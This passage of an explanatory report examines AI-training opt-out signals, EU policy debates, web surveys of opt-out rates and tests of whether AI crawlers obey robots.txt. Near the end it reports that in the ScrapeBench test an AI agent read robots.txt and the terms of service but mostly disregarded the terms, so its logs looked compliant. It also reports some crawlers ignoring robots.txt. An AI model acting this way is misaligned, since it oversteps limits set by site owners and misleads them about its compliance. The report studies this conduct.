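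| Content Signals | Someone with access to the server, or Cloudflare as a platform default | No date in the signal; web archives may help | Everything under a path | Search, AI input, AI training | No |
| RSL 1.0 | Someone with access to the server | Web archives may help | Whatever the licence file lists | Six categories, with optional payment terms | Not if only the site links to it |
| IPTC/PLUS | Unproven; anyone can edit the fields | Unproven; dates are editable too | The image file | From all mining to generative AI training only | Yes, until software strips it |
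| C2PA/CAWG | The holder of the signing key | Provable if the manifest has a trusted timestamp | The signed file | Data mining, AI training, generative AI training | Yes, until software strips it |
| TDM·AI or another fingerprint registry | The holder of an account or key | The entry date, if the registry records it reliably | Any copy that matches the code | Depends on the vocabulary it adopts | Mostly; heavy edits can defeat the match |

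### What signatures, accounts and timestamps prove

A robots.txt file has no signature. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) mention proposed wording that lists the missing signature among the technical limits of such signals, because a recipient cannot authenticate their origin.

A signature on a photo's metadata would improve on this. The signing software computes a short digest of the image and the refusal and encrypts it with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to verify that the holder of the private key signed this exact image and refusal. A certificate can link the key to a name. But the holder may be a camera or an editing program, and the Disruptive Competition Project rightly notes that the signature does not show who owns the copyright.

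With a trusted timestamp, an independent service signs the digest together with the current time, which proves that the refusal existed by then. The photographer could use it to show that a refusal dates from August and not from a week before the lawsuit, but it would not show when the company made its copy.

A registry account shows that the same person made a series of declarations and, if the registry checks identity documents, who that person is. The account does not show that the works belong to them. Suppose a blogger copies a photo from someone else's website and registers it before the photographer has heard of the registry. The blogger's entry would be false despite having a verified name, a valid signature and an earlier date than any entry the photographer makes later. To refute it, the photographer would need evidence such as the original camera file or a contract. Even a correct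 entry can go out of date when the owner sells the copyright. A signature could make a paper trail like GEMA's harder to forge but could not replace it.

A registry of refusals can check ownership less strictly than a registry of licences, because a false refusal only keeps one image out of a dataset. A false permission lets a company use a work whose owner never agreed, and a false claim to a licence fee sends the money to the wrong person. A registry of refusals would still need some protection against bulk claims over old paintings and other works in the public domain.

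Stronger proof of identity can also put people at risk. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, C2PA left identity features out of its specification because human rights groups warned that they would endanger journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents. A photographer who publishes anonymously from a dictatorship may have good reason to prefer an unsigned opt-out.

### One photograph on three websites

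Suppose a photographer publishes a picture on a personal website whose only robots.txt rule disallows GPTBot. An agency that sells the photographer's work also shows the picture, and its server sends "tdm-reservation: 1" with the page. A travel blog has reposted the picture without permission and has no opt-out signal. ExampleBot, an invented crawler that collects images for AI training, visits all three sites.

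The photographer's robots.txt file has no rule for ExampleBot and none for "*", so under RFC 9309 ExampleBot may fetch the picture. The rule against GPTBot may mean that the photographer dislikes AI training in general, objects only to OpenAI, or copied the lines from a template when GPTBot was the only AI crawler people talked about. The file shows only that the site refused a different crawler, which would be hard to call an express reservation against ExampleBot's operator.

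The agency's header is much clearer. If ExampleBot's software looks for TDMRep, it can detect that someone has reserved the rights to mine the page's content, and it may find an address for licence requests in the policy file. The header does not show whether the agency represents the photographer. Many sites also deliver images from a separate server, and if the agency configured the header only for its web pages, a crawler that requests the image directly receives no reservation.

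The blog has no machine-readable opt-out, and nothing on the page shows ExampleBot that the blogger, rather than the photographer, is responsible for its absence. If ExampleBot's operator kept the agency's copy or a fingerprint of it, software could match the two pictures. It is unsettled whether the agency's reservation would then cover the copy on the blog. The wording of Article 4(3) favours the photographer because it refers to the use of works, not of particular copies. A company could answer that a reservation is not made "in an appropriate manner" if nobody who downloads the copy can find it. Under the Hamburg appeal court's reasoning, this answer becomes weaker as tools for recognising copies improve.

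If GPTBot obeys the rule, it never obtains the picture from the photographer's site. If it later comes across the blog, OpenAI has no copy from that site to compare with the reposted one. Obeying a location-based signal can therefore leave a company less able to recognise the same work elsewhere. A fingerprint registry would solve this, because the company could check the blog's copy against the registered code without having downloaded the original. Embedded metadata might also help if the photographer added it before uploading the picture and the blog's software did not strip it.

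### The search for a shared vocabulary

A developer who wants to honour all these formats has to translate them into one set of instructions. Suppose its software recognises only "training allowed" and "training refused". A TDMRep reservation becomes "training refused", and the software no longer records that the reservation also covers other text and data mining. A PLUS field that refuses only generative AI also becomes "training refused", which keeps the photo out of a system that only sorts pictures by subject. An outsider who audits the developer will find mismatches but cannot tell whether they are violations or differences in translation.

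Keller therefore wants to keep a common vocabulary of uses separate from the technical means of attaching it to content and from the legal consequences. In his comparison at the end of 2025, the vocabularies agreed most closely on the concept of training, while "search" was one of the least stable concepts. Older vocabularies distinguished training generative AI from other AI training, but Content Signals and RSL did not.

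The IETF had set up its AI Preferences working group to write such a vocabulary. According to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group started in January 2025 with a deadline of August 2025, which it later moved to August 2026. Work stalled after a meeting in London in July 2025. Publishers wanted to be able to refuse AI summaries and other uses by finished models. AI developers objected, and public-interest participants feared that such refusals would give site owners more control than copyright does. Publishers also wanted to stay in search results while refusing AI uses, but companies that run search engines replied that search now depends too heavily on AI for that. Participants also disagreed about a catch-all category modelled on the EU's definition of text and data mining.

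IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) described the group in November 2025 as effectively "back to square one" after a failed last call, the final round of comments on a draft. By the end of the year, the chairs had cut the vocabulary to foundation-model training and traditional search, but members had not agreed on either.

They made some progress in 2026. At a meeting in April, most participants preferred a broad definition of AI training, partly because a company could otherwise train a model for a non-generative purpose and later use it to generate content. The group also separated access to a page from use of its content. By September the draft had three categories, train-ai, ai-use and search, and the AI観測ラボ guide shows how a site would write a refusal:

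```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Under the draft, such a line may not be a complete refusal. If a site adds "search=y", a search service may train AI models on its pages, even if the site also says "train-ai=n", as long as the service uses those models only within search. If a site does not mention a use, its preference for that use counts as unknown, not as consent. Preferences in robots.txt apply only to pages that the crawler may fetch, so they do not cover disallowed pages. If robots.txt and an HTTP header disagree about the same use, the refusal normally applies.

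The draft is still not a standard, and the group has also missed its second deadline. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (Kelley), a simpler proposal, appeared on 30 October 2026. It is an individual submission by an Anthropic employee and has no formal standing at the IETF. It puts the name of a purpose where robots.txt normally has the name of a crawler. A site would write an ordinary group with a "User-agent" line for AI training and "Disallow: /" under it, which many existing crawlers could parse without new grammar. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their support, and Cooper (2026) says in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that all four have committed to deploying it by 2027. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, thinks it could become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides, but regrets that it offers no equivalent for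 search.

This would let the photographer refuse training by all four companies with one rule. It has the same weakness as Content Signals when it comes to checking, because the crawlers may still visit for purposes other than training.

Companies may also interpret the same line differently. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the signal as covering "foundational generative AI training". Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google it will also cover grounding, the use of retrieved pages in Gemini's answers. A site owner who only wants to stay out of training data would therefore also refuse grounding at Google. Rijo also reports that Microsoft will stop treating its older NoArchive and NoCache tags as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so an unchanged page with one of these tags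 will be opted out of Microsoft's AI uses in February but not in March. Anyone interpreting an archived page will need the company's documentation from the same date.

### The Commission's list of protocols

The European Commission has been trying to decide which formats developers must recognise besides robots.txt. It consulted the public from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, in support of the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers. It planned to follow the consultation with an information session and two workshops, and then a list of generally agreed protocols. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, the Commission would review the list at least every two years.

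The questionnaire took its seven candidates from *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective*, a May 2025 study by the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). Keller considers this starting point outdated. Spawning's registry and its ai.txt file were defunct by the time the consultation opened, and two other candidates, JPEG Trust and the Open Rights Data Exchange, do not currently work as opt-outs. That left TDMRep, the C2PA entries and TDM·AI, which nobody was using yet. Content Signals and RSL were missing because they appeared after the study.

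*AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a note by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, says the consultation revealed strong disagreement. The first workshop, on 2 June 2026, did not resolve the disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second, according to the Disruptive Competition Project. The Commission had not published the list by October 2026. Creative Commons' *Key Issues*, dated 19 October 2026, still records "No agreed standard".

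CCIA argues in a blog post that the Commission should leave opt-out formats to international standards bodies, especially the IETF. It considers only robots.txt mature enough and thinks mandatory European formats would raise costs and split the web. It also says that TDMRep adds nothing to robots.txt and can contradict it, for example when a site reserves its rights through TDMRep but allows GPTBot in robots.txt. CCIA further complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops, which left AI developers underrepresented.

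A site can let a crawler in and still reserve the right to mine the content it finds, so the supposed contradiction is weaker than it looks. The IETF group itself now treats access and use as separate matters. CCIA's objection to embedded metadata is stronger, because metadata often disappears and does not prove ownership. But robots.txt does not prove ownership either, and it stays on the site when the work is copied elsewhere. Waiting for the IETF has also worked poorly so far, partly because the companies and publishers that disagree in Brussels are also disagreeing there.

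CEPIC wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata alongside robots.txt, TDMRep and C2PA. Its members sell licences for images and have used the fields for more than 20 years, so recognition would require little change from them. It would also mean little extra work for developers, because reading a metadata field takes far less effort than interpreting a page of terms. An opt-out in the metadata of the mountain hut picture would work on the agency's site and on any blog that copied the file unchanged. However, a developer could not treat a missing field as evidence that the owner had no objection.

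In 2023 Keller and Warso wanted the Commission to name suitable protocols as a stopgap until an independent standard emerged. By January 2026 Keller no longer thought it realistic or even desirable for everyone to adopt the same mechanism, and proposed agreeing on a common vocabulary instead. A common vocabulary would make it possible to compare the agency's TDMRep header with a rule in robots.txt, but the blog's copy would still carry no opt-out signal.

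Creative Commons, which publishes the widely used open licences, proposes both a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. Of the four positions, only this one would help much with the reposted photo, and only if the registry identifies works by their content rather than by web address. The photographer would also have to know that the registry exists.

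## What web surveys show about who opts out

Anyone can download a website's robots.txt, so researchers can count opt-outs without help from site owners or AI companies. Their results range from under 1% of sites to 60%, mostly because they surveyed different sites and counted different things. The files also give some evidence of who chose to opt out. For example, when thousands of online shops publish the same lines, the shop owners probably did not write them.

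### Five national webs in October 2026

In October 2026 Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded in its July to September crawls, plus Polish domains from other sources. Of these, 3,445,751 responded. The domain lists covered between 13.4% (Germany) and 31.0% (Poland) of each country's registered domains.

A site counted as opting out if it had a TDMRep reservation, a robots.txt group that disallowed a named AI crawler from the whole site, a Content Signals line with "ai-train=no", or a noai tag, an informal marker that originated in a 2022 policy of the art platform DeviantArt. A refusal in ordinary language also counted if it appeared in robots.txt comments or in llms.txt or ai.txt, two text files that some sites use to address AI systems. The hotel's two lines against CCBot would have counted, but a rule against all crawlers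 would not, because it doesn't mention AI use.

By this definition, 45,837 sites opted out, or 1.3% of the total. The rate was 0.70% in Germany, 2.08% in Poland, 2.94% in Slovakia and 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Hungary's rate was between Germany's and Poland's. Including sites that block all crawlers raises the range only slightly, to 1.19–4.03%.

Lawenda tested the classification against labels that a language model had assigned to 300 sites without seeing the results. The two agreed on 299. Because both readings were automated, their agreement is weak evidence of how a lawyer would read the files, but most of the signals are simple enough that this hardly matters. Missed opt-outs are harder to rule out. Among 100 sites that had no recorded opt-out but contained suspicious words, the labels showed one missed opt-out. Because this check was so small, the survey could have missed up to about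 a quarter of all opt-outs, though the overall rate would still be below 2%.

### Which signals sites use

Crawler rules in robots.txt and Content Signals are the main mechanism for more than 93% of opt-outs in every country. TDMRep, the format written for Article 4, is the main mechanism for at most 1.73%. Lawenda found between one and 173 domains per country with an opt-out in a TDMRep file.

TDMRep is rare even among publishers, whose industry developed it. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey of about 500 publishers, found a TDMRep file on nine sites, while 38.1% of the publishers disallow GPTBot. The noai tag is also rare, appearing on fewer than 0.2% of the million most visited websites, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). *From robots.txt to ai.txt* (Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues) studied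 about 4 million domains and found robots.txt dominant, with ai.txt emerging mainly on technology-focused sites.

A developer who reads only robots.txt would see nearly all the opt-outs that Lawenda counted. This supports the technology companies' view that robots.txt is the only mature format, at least for web pages. Lawenda did not look inside image files, so the survey provides no evidence about the metadata that picture agencies want the Commission to recognise.

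Most crawler rules name individual crawlers, and many sites name very few. Of the sites that opt out this way, between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) list only one operator's crawlers. Only 18% (Hungary) to 53% (Poland) block CCBot, and the rest leave their pages open to Common Crawl, the archive that supplies many training datasets. Lawenda notes that in *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, the Dutch case about news feeds, the judges found it insufficient for a robots.txt to exclude only certain AI crawlers. If other courts took the same view, a large share of the opt-outs in these statistics would not be valid reservations.

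Refusals in website terms were very rare. In each country, Lawenda took 8,000 sites that linked to a page of terms or legal notices and searched up to two such pages per site for refusals of text and data mining or AI training. The estimated share of reachable sites with such a refusal ranges from 0.005% in Slovakia to 0.092% in Poland. Even in Germany, where two thirds of sites link to such a page, counting refusals that appear only on these pages would add about 5% to the number of opt-outs.

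An older survey, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), examined 14,000 domains behind three open training datasets and found restrictive terms much more often than Lawenda did, on 15.7% of a random sample. The gap is probably mainly because the older survey included terms that prohibit crawling in general. Lawenda's search would probably have missed such terms, including the photo agency's in *Kneschke v LAION*, so its figures undercount the terms a rightholder might rely on.

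The low figures also make it harder to rely on language models to read the terms. If 0.092% of sites refuse explicitly and a model misclassifies 1% of all sites, it will wrongly flag about eleven sites for every refusal it finds.

### Defaults and switches

Lawenda also tried to establish who had written each robots.txt by comparing the files with the templates that platforms and hosting companies use for their customers. If a file matches a template that includes the opt-out unless the owner changes it, the opt-out is a platform default. These defaults come from the e-commerce platforms Shoptet and IdoSell and the German hosting company PixelX. If the owner has to switch the opt-out on, as with Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and a setting in the website builder Squarespace, Lawenda calls it a vendor option. A file that matches no template but is identical, byte for byte, on at least two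 opted-out sites probably comes from a plugin or a list that people copy. Lawenda classifies all other files as individual.

Lawenda identified Shoptet's shops by parts of the file other than the opt-out line, such as the shopping cart paths, so the survey also includes shops without an opt-out. Identifying them by the opt-out line would have produced a 100% opt-out rate by construction. Lawenda could not avoid this problem for PixelX, because only the opt-out file identifies PixelX's customers. PixelX serves that file to every site that has no robots.txt of its own, so the hotel in the example would opt out by doing nothing if it rented its site there.

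| Vendor | What the owner has to do to opt out | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Poland) | Nothing | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary) | Nothing | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Switch it on | 0.19% |

These vendors have different customers in different countries, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, it's hard to believe that Polish merchants object to AI training 500 times as often as Squarespace's customers. The timing at Shoptet is stronger evidence. On 23 of 25 shops that Lawenda checked in web archives, the line appeared between a capture in mid-August 2026 and the next one in the first half of September. The merchants cannot all have decided in the same few weeks. Lawenda also opened a trial shop in November and found that the option to refuse AI training was preselected.

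Platform defaults account for 78% of the listed Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Without each country's most common template, the Czech rate falls from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. A survey in July 2026, before Shoptet introduced the line, would presumably have found a Czech rate near 1%. In Lawenda's statistical model, the difference between the Czech and German rates falls from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33 once the model accounts for each site's platform. The national rates alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that Czech site owners object to AI training five times as often as German ones.

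Individual files make up 42% of the opt-outs in Poland, 51% in Hungary and 58% in Germany, but according to the labels, software generated 43% of these files. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences such as blank lines and the site's own address, only 0.23% to 0.44% of all reachable sites had an opt-out file that no other site shared. On these lists, fewer than one site in 200 has an opt-out that its owner may have written, and some of those owners will have had a web designer do it.

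The same caution applies to the rapid growth recorded in earlier surveys. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) used data that the HTTP Archive collects from millions of sites every month. The number of sites with rules for GPTBot rose from zero to almost 125,000 in August 2023, the month OpenAI documented the crawler, and to 578,000 by November. Calvano reads the increase as a sign of how site owners feel about AI training, but also suspects that platforms such as Squarespace and Cloudflare added some of the rules automatically. At the time, nobody had separated the rules that owners chose from those that platforms added. The survey data can't settle the legal question of whether a default the owner never touched counts as the rightholder's choice.

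### The opt-outs missing from Common Crawl's lists

Lawenda's five lists, like any survey sample drawn from Common Crawl, tend to exclude the sites that a survey of opt-outs is meant to find. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that opts out by disallowing it rarely enters the archive or a list of domains taken from it.

The Slovak registry publishes all 493,505 registered .sk domains, so Lawenda could measure the error on a random sample. Of the 10,000 domains drawn, 7,787 were reachable, and Lawenda compared those on the Common Crawl list with the rest.

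| Slovak registry sample | Reachable sites | Opt out | Of which block CCBot | Of which do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the Common Crawl list | 2,010 | 2.94% | 0.35% | 2.59% |
| Missing from the list | 5,777 | 4.78% | 2.75% | 2.03% |
| Whole sample | 7,787 | 4.30% | 2.13% | 2.17% |

The last two columns, which give percentages of all reachable sites in the row, show why. Sites that opt out without blocking CCBot are about as common on the list as off it, and the small difference could be chance. Sites that block CCBot are almost eight times as common off the list as on it.

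A researcher who had only the list and applied its rate of 2.94% to all 7,787 sites would expect 229 opt-outs. There were 335, so the estimate would miss about a third of them. The random sample's 95% confidence interval runs from 3.87% to 4.78%, and even the lower end is well above the list's rate.

The list is also unrepresentative of the sites that opt out. Of the 47 sites in the sample that used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, 46 were missing from the list, because that file blocks CCBot. Shoptet's line doesn't block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list. As a result, platform defaults account for 71% of the opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the registry sample, where individual files make up 47%. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, and the share of opted-out sites that also block CCBot is probably too low in all five countries.

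The size of the error outside Slovakia is unknown because the other four registries do not publish their lists, but the Polish data suggest an error in the same direction. Of the Polish sites in the July to September crawls, 1.32% opt out, compared with 7.78% of the Polish domains that Lawenda found by following links. Those domains are not a random sample, however, because sites that others link to may well be larger and better managed than most.

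### Popular sites, news sites and training data

Most other surveys start from popular websites and find much higher rates. In August and September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPTBot was fully blocked by 10.6% of the million most visited sites in Google Chrome, 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 25.2% of the top thousand. Lawenda also finds higher rates among popular sites within individual countries. Sites on Tranco, a public popularity ranking, make up about 1% of each national list but opt out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as unranked sites. Of the 131 German sites in Tranco's top 10,000, 31.3% opt out, compared with 0.70% of German sites overall.

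Large sites have content that AI developers want and staff who can maintain a robots.txt. Many small sites would rather be visible in AI search, or have never considered opting out. These explanations are guesses, because none of the surveys asked site owners for their reasons.

Blocking rates depend as much on the type of content, and on how that type is defined, as on a site's popularity. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report a rate of 4.0% for shopping sites and more than 14% for sites that Cloudflare classifies as news and politics. The rate is 34.2% for news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the accuracy and political leaning of media. Of the outlets it rates highly for factual reporting, 55.4% block GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it rates low. The study's rate for "news" can therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 55%, depending on which sites are counted as news.

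Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used the same ratings and found that 60.0% of reputable news sites fully disallowed at least one of 63 AI crawlers, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. For GPTBot alone, the share of reputable sites was 52.5%, close to the 55.4% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for highly rated outlets, so the two surveys agree fairly well when they count the same thing on similar sites.

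These percentages also depend on which sites are in the denominator. The 9.1% covers only misinformation sites that have a robots.txt. Among all 672 misinformation sites that were online, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 45 with a refusal, or 6.7%. Calvano reports that 94% of 12 million sites have a robots.txt, but the published query first discards every site whose server did not return the file successfully, so the 94% is the share of returned files that contain at least one rule. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a robots.txt on only 55.6% of their sites.

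Calvano found that almost 21% of the top thousand sites have some rule for GPTBot, but some of these rules allow the crawler at least some access. Vimeo, for instance, allows GPTBot to crawl its blog and marketing pages and blocks it from the rest of the site.

Surveys of training data often count text instead of sites. Longpre and colleagues studied the 2,000 domains that contributed the most text to each of three datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. By April 2024, 26.5% of these domains fully blocked at least one crawler from a group of AI companies and web archives, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Measured in tokens, the restricted share was 5.0% of C4 and 6.6% of RefinedWeb, up from about 1% in mid-2023. These figures are old, but the random sample's 3.4% is within the range that Lawenda measured two and a half years later. The large increase since then has been mostly on prominent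 sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites rose early, from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025.

Counting by item can produce even more striking rates. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audits 11.6 million captioned images from the 50 largest base domains in a dataset. Of the images whose site mentions GPTBot in its robots.txt, 93% are on sites that disallow the crawler completely. These make up 47% of all the images audited. Both figures depend on the decisions of a few dozen hosting services and platforms, because all the images come from just 50 base domains.

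| Survey | Sites | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda, October 2026 | Listed domains in five countries | Any AI-specific opt-out | 0.70% to 3.82% |
| Lawenda, October 2026 | Random sample of .sk domains | Any AI-specific opt-out | 4.30% |
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | Random sample from three training datasets | Full block of at least one listed crawler | 3.4% |
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | Top 2,000 domains by amount of text | Full block of at least one listed crawler | 26.5% |
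| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | Million most visited sites | Full block of GPTBot | 10.6% |
| IPTC, 2026 | About 500 publishers | Full block of GPTBot | 38.1% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, May 2025 | Reputable news sites with a robots.txt | Full block of at least one of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% |

The random sample is the best guide to how many rightholders on the open web have reserved their rights, although it covers one small country and counts domains rather than people. The surveys of popular sites are more relevant to how much sought-after text is off limits.

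A falling opt-out rate could reflect licensing deals rather than a change of mind about unpaid use. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, noticed that some popular sites had removed their restrictions, probably because they had signed licences with AI companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list newspapers, including *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, that allow OpenAI's crawlers but disallow others. A count of GPTBot restrictions can't distinguish a newspaper that OpenAI pays from one whose publisher has never heard of GPTBot.

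### Refusals that leave no trace in the files

A site can also refuse a crawler by withholding its pages. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting each news site's home page under a neutral name, then under the names ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, and then under the neutral name again to exclude sites that had gone offline. When the request came from "ClaudeBot", 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites withheld the page, a much smaller gap than the one between the two groups in robots.txt.

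A site's robots.txt often doesn't match what the site actually blocks. Of the 486 reputable sites that blocked both crawler names, fewer than half also disallowed both in robots.txt. Of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both, only one did. The test detects only blocks triggered by a crawler's name. If a site's provider recognises the real ClaudeBot by other means, a researcher using that name may get through and record no block.

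Much of this blocking happens in the networks of companies such as Cloudflare, which since July 2025 has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Lawenda points out that network-level blocks do not appear in the files the survey collected, so these companies probably have more influence than the survey shows.

These defences can also block the researchers' own crawlers. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports that between 7% and 15% of 10,000 websites blocked an automated browser, depending on its configuration. Blocking depended on the site's infrastructure provider, not its popularity. Sites missing from a survey are therefore likely to be customers of the same few companies, which also offer the settings that block AI crawlers. IPTC reduces the problem by counting publishers that disallow its crawler, as long as it can read their robots.txt.

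Even a perfect record of every file would describe websites, not works. If the hotel were in Lawenda's data, it would appear as one domain with one opt-out, and the hiking article's writer would not appear at all. Some opt-outs also fail to reach the company they were meant for. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", two names that Anthropic says are not its own, but left ClaudeBot, the crawler it documents, allowed in their robots.txt. The owners of those sites evidently wanted to keep Anthropic out.

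## What tests and server logs show about crawlers

Site owners who disallowed "anthropic-ai" in robots.txt could learn only from their server logs whether Anthropic's crawler stayed away. A web server normally records the time of each request, the network address it came from, the page requested and the user agent. Researchers can therefore set up a website, choose the rules in its robots.txt and use the log to see how crawlers respond.

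### How to test a crawler

Suppose a researcher publishes 50 web pages and links to them from other sites so that crawlers will find them. In the first month, robots.txt allows everything, and a hypothetical crawler called ExampleBot fetches robots.txt several times and 40 of the pages. The researcher then disallows ExampleBot in robots.txt. In the second month, ExampleBot still fetches robots.txt but none of the pages.

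This is good evidence that ExampleBot obeys robots.txt, because the researcher changed only the rule. Without the first month's log, the researcher couldn't rule out that ExampleBot would have skipped the pages anyway. The continued requests for robots.txt show that it was still visiting the site. If it had read the new file and kept fetching pages, the log would be similarly good evidence of disobedience, provided that the visitor was ExampleBot and not another program using its name.

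Tests like this are more trustworthy than a log that a publisher submits in a lawsuit. The researcher knows exactly when the rule changed and has no claim against the crawler's operator. The publisher has a stake in the result and could edit the log, which is usually a plain text file. But test sites are new and unimportant, and Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) caution in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that AI services may treat established sites differently from the two new domains they used.

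### Crawlers that collect training data

*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, which reported that popular sites were removing their restrictions, also tested crawlers directly. The researchers set up two websites that refused AI crawlers, one with a rule against all crawlers and the other with a list of crawlers blocked by name. They ran the test from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted by the researchers. Seven of them obeyed robots.txt, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, visited once without requesting the file. OpenAI uses that name for fetches on behalf of a user, and the researchers could not explain the visit because they had not requested one.

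The result is fairly reassuring about the best-known training crawlers, but it covers few of the others. Three of the 24 names on the researchers' list do not belong to real crawlers, and twelve of the other 21 crawlers never visited, so the test provides no evidence about those twelve.

The evidence identifying Bytespider is also weaker than the evidence identifying GPTBot. OpenAI publishes the network addresses that GPTBot uses, but ByteDance did not publish any for Bytespider. For crawlers without published addresses, the researchers searched the web for other reports that linked the crawler's name to similar addresses. They probably identified Bytespider correctly, but ByteDance could dispute the finding more easily than OpenAI could dispute those about GPTBot.

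Results from a wider range of bots are less favourable. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues that compared three versions of robots.txt. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, and many bots rarely checked the file. AI assistants and AI data scrapers complied less than search-optimisation bots but more than many search engine crawlers.

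A bot that never opens robots.txt behaves the same way under every version, so its compliance falls when the rules get stricter. Falling compliance therefore does not necessarily mean that bots read the stricter rules and rejected them. Kim and colleagues also attribute part of the disobedience of otherwise respectful bots to malicious programs that use those bots' names. If a fake GPTBot ignores a rule, a researcher who relies on the user agent will count that against OpenAI.

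### Crawlers that fetch a page for a user

When someone asks a chatbot about hiking near a hotel, the service may fetch the hotel's page to answer. Chen and colleagues cite figures showing that such fetches grew more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network during 2025. The robots.txt standard was written for automated clients and does not mention fetches that a user triggers, so companies have adopted different policies. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for these fetches. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a person initiates the visit.

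In November 2024, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested AI assistants by asking them to open pages on the study's two sites. The built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta requested robots.txt first and did not fetch pages that it disallowed. Of the 23 crawlers behind third-party apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never requested the file, and only one fetched it and obeyed it.

By autumn 2026, ChatGPT-User no longer requested robots.txt in tests by Chen and colleagues. They sent questions about their own pages to the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and tagged each web address to identify which service had caused a visit. Anthropic's Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the previous hour in 99.9% of its page fetches. The researchers saw no robots.txt requests that they could attribute to xAI.

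Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but their logs show only that the file went unread. Both test sites allowed every crawler on every page, so there was no ban to break. The conclusion is still reasonable for OpenAI, because a fetcher can't obey a file it hasn't read, although it could in principle use a copy that another OpenAI crawler had downloaded. The evidence against xAI is weaker. Its fetcher looks like an ordinary browser, and a request for robots.txt carries no tag, so the researchers could have mistaken one from xAI for someone else's.

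They also tested ten consumer apps. One requested robots.txt before its first page, five did not, two cases were unclear, and two apps fetched no page.

An AI agent can request robots.txt and still break a website's rules. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tests whether agents comply with those rules when they scrape a site. The OpenAI model it tested, GPT, fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service in 82.8% of cases, but complied in only 14.2%. In almost 70% of the violations, the agent found that robots.txt allowed scraping and then disregarded the terms. The server's log would show requests for both documents, so the agent could appear to be following the rules.

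If the hotel disallows only GPTBot and later finds ChatGPT-User in its log, it has no evidence of a breach to support a complaint about training, because the rule did not cover ChatGPT-User. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* points out that the page could still reach a training dataset if the company trains on its users' conversations.

PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that TollBit found 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reaching addresses disallowed by robots.txt. TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies for access, so it gains if publishers stop trusting robots.txt. OpenAI's documented exception for user requests answers such accusations against ChatGPT-User on the grounds that the rules don't apply, without denying that the fetches happened. TollBit's figure is poor evidence about training crawlers, which OpenAI does not exempt.

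Cloudflare has a similar interest. In December 2024 it launched Robotcop, which turns a site's robots.txt into firewall rules that Cloudflare's network enforces, according to PPC Land. Cloudflare's traffic figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot count the traffic themselves. The university tests are easier to check, and Chen and colleagues have published their code and data.

### A rule that changes at noon

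Suppose the hotel disallows ExampleBot at noon on Monday, and the log shows ExampleBot fetching the hiking article at 7 pm. RFC 9309 lets crawlers reuse a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so whether the fetch was a breach depends on when ExampleBot last downloaded the file.

| Last robots.txt request in the log | Copy in use at 7 pm on Monday | What the log supports |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 am | 10 hours old, without the new rule | No breach of the standard |
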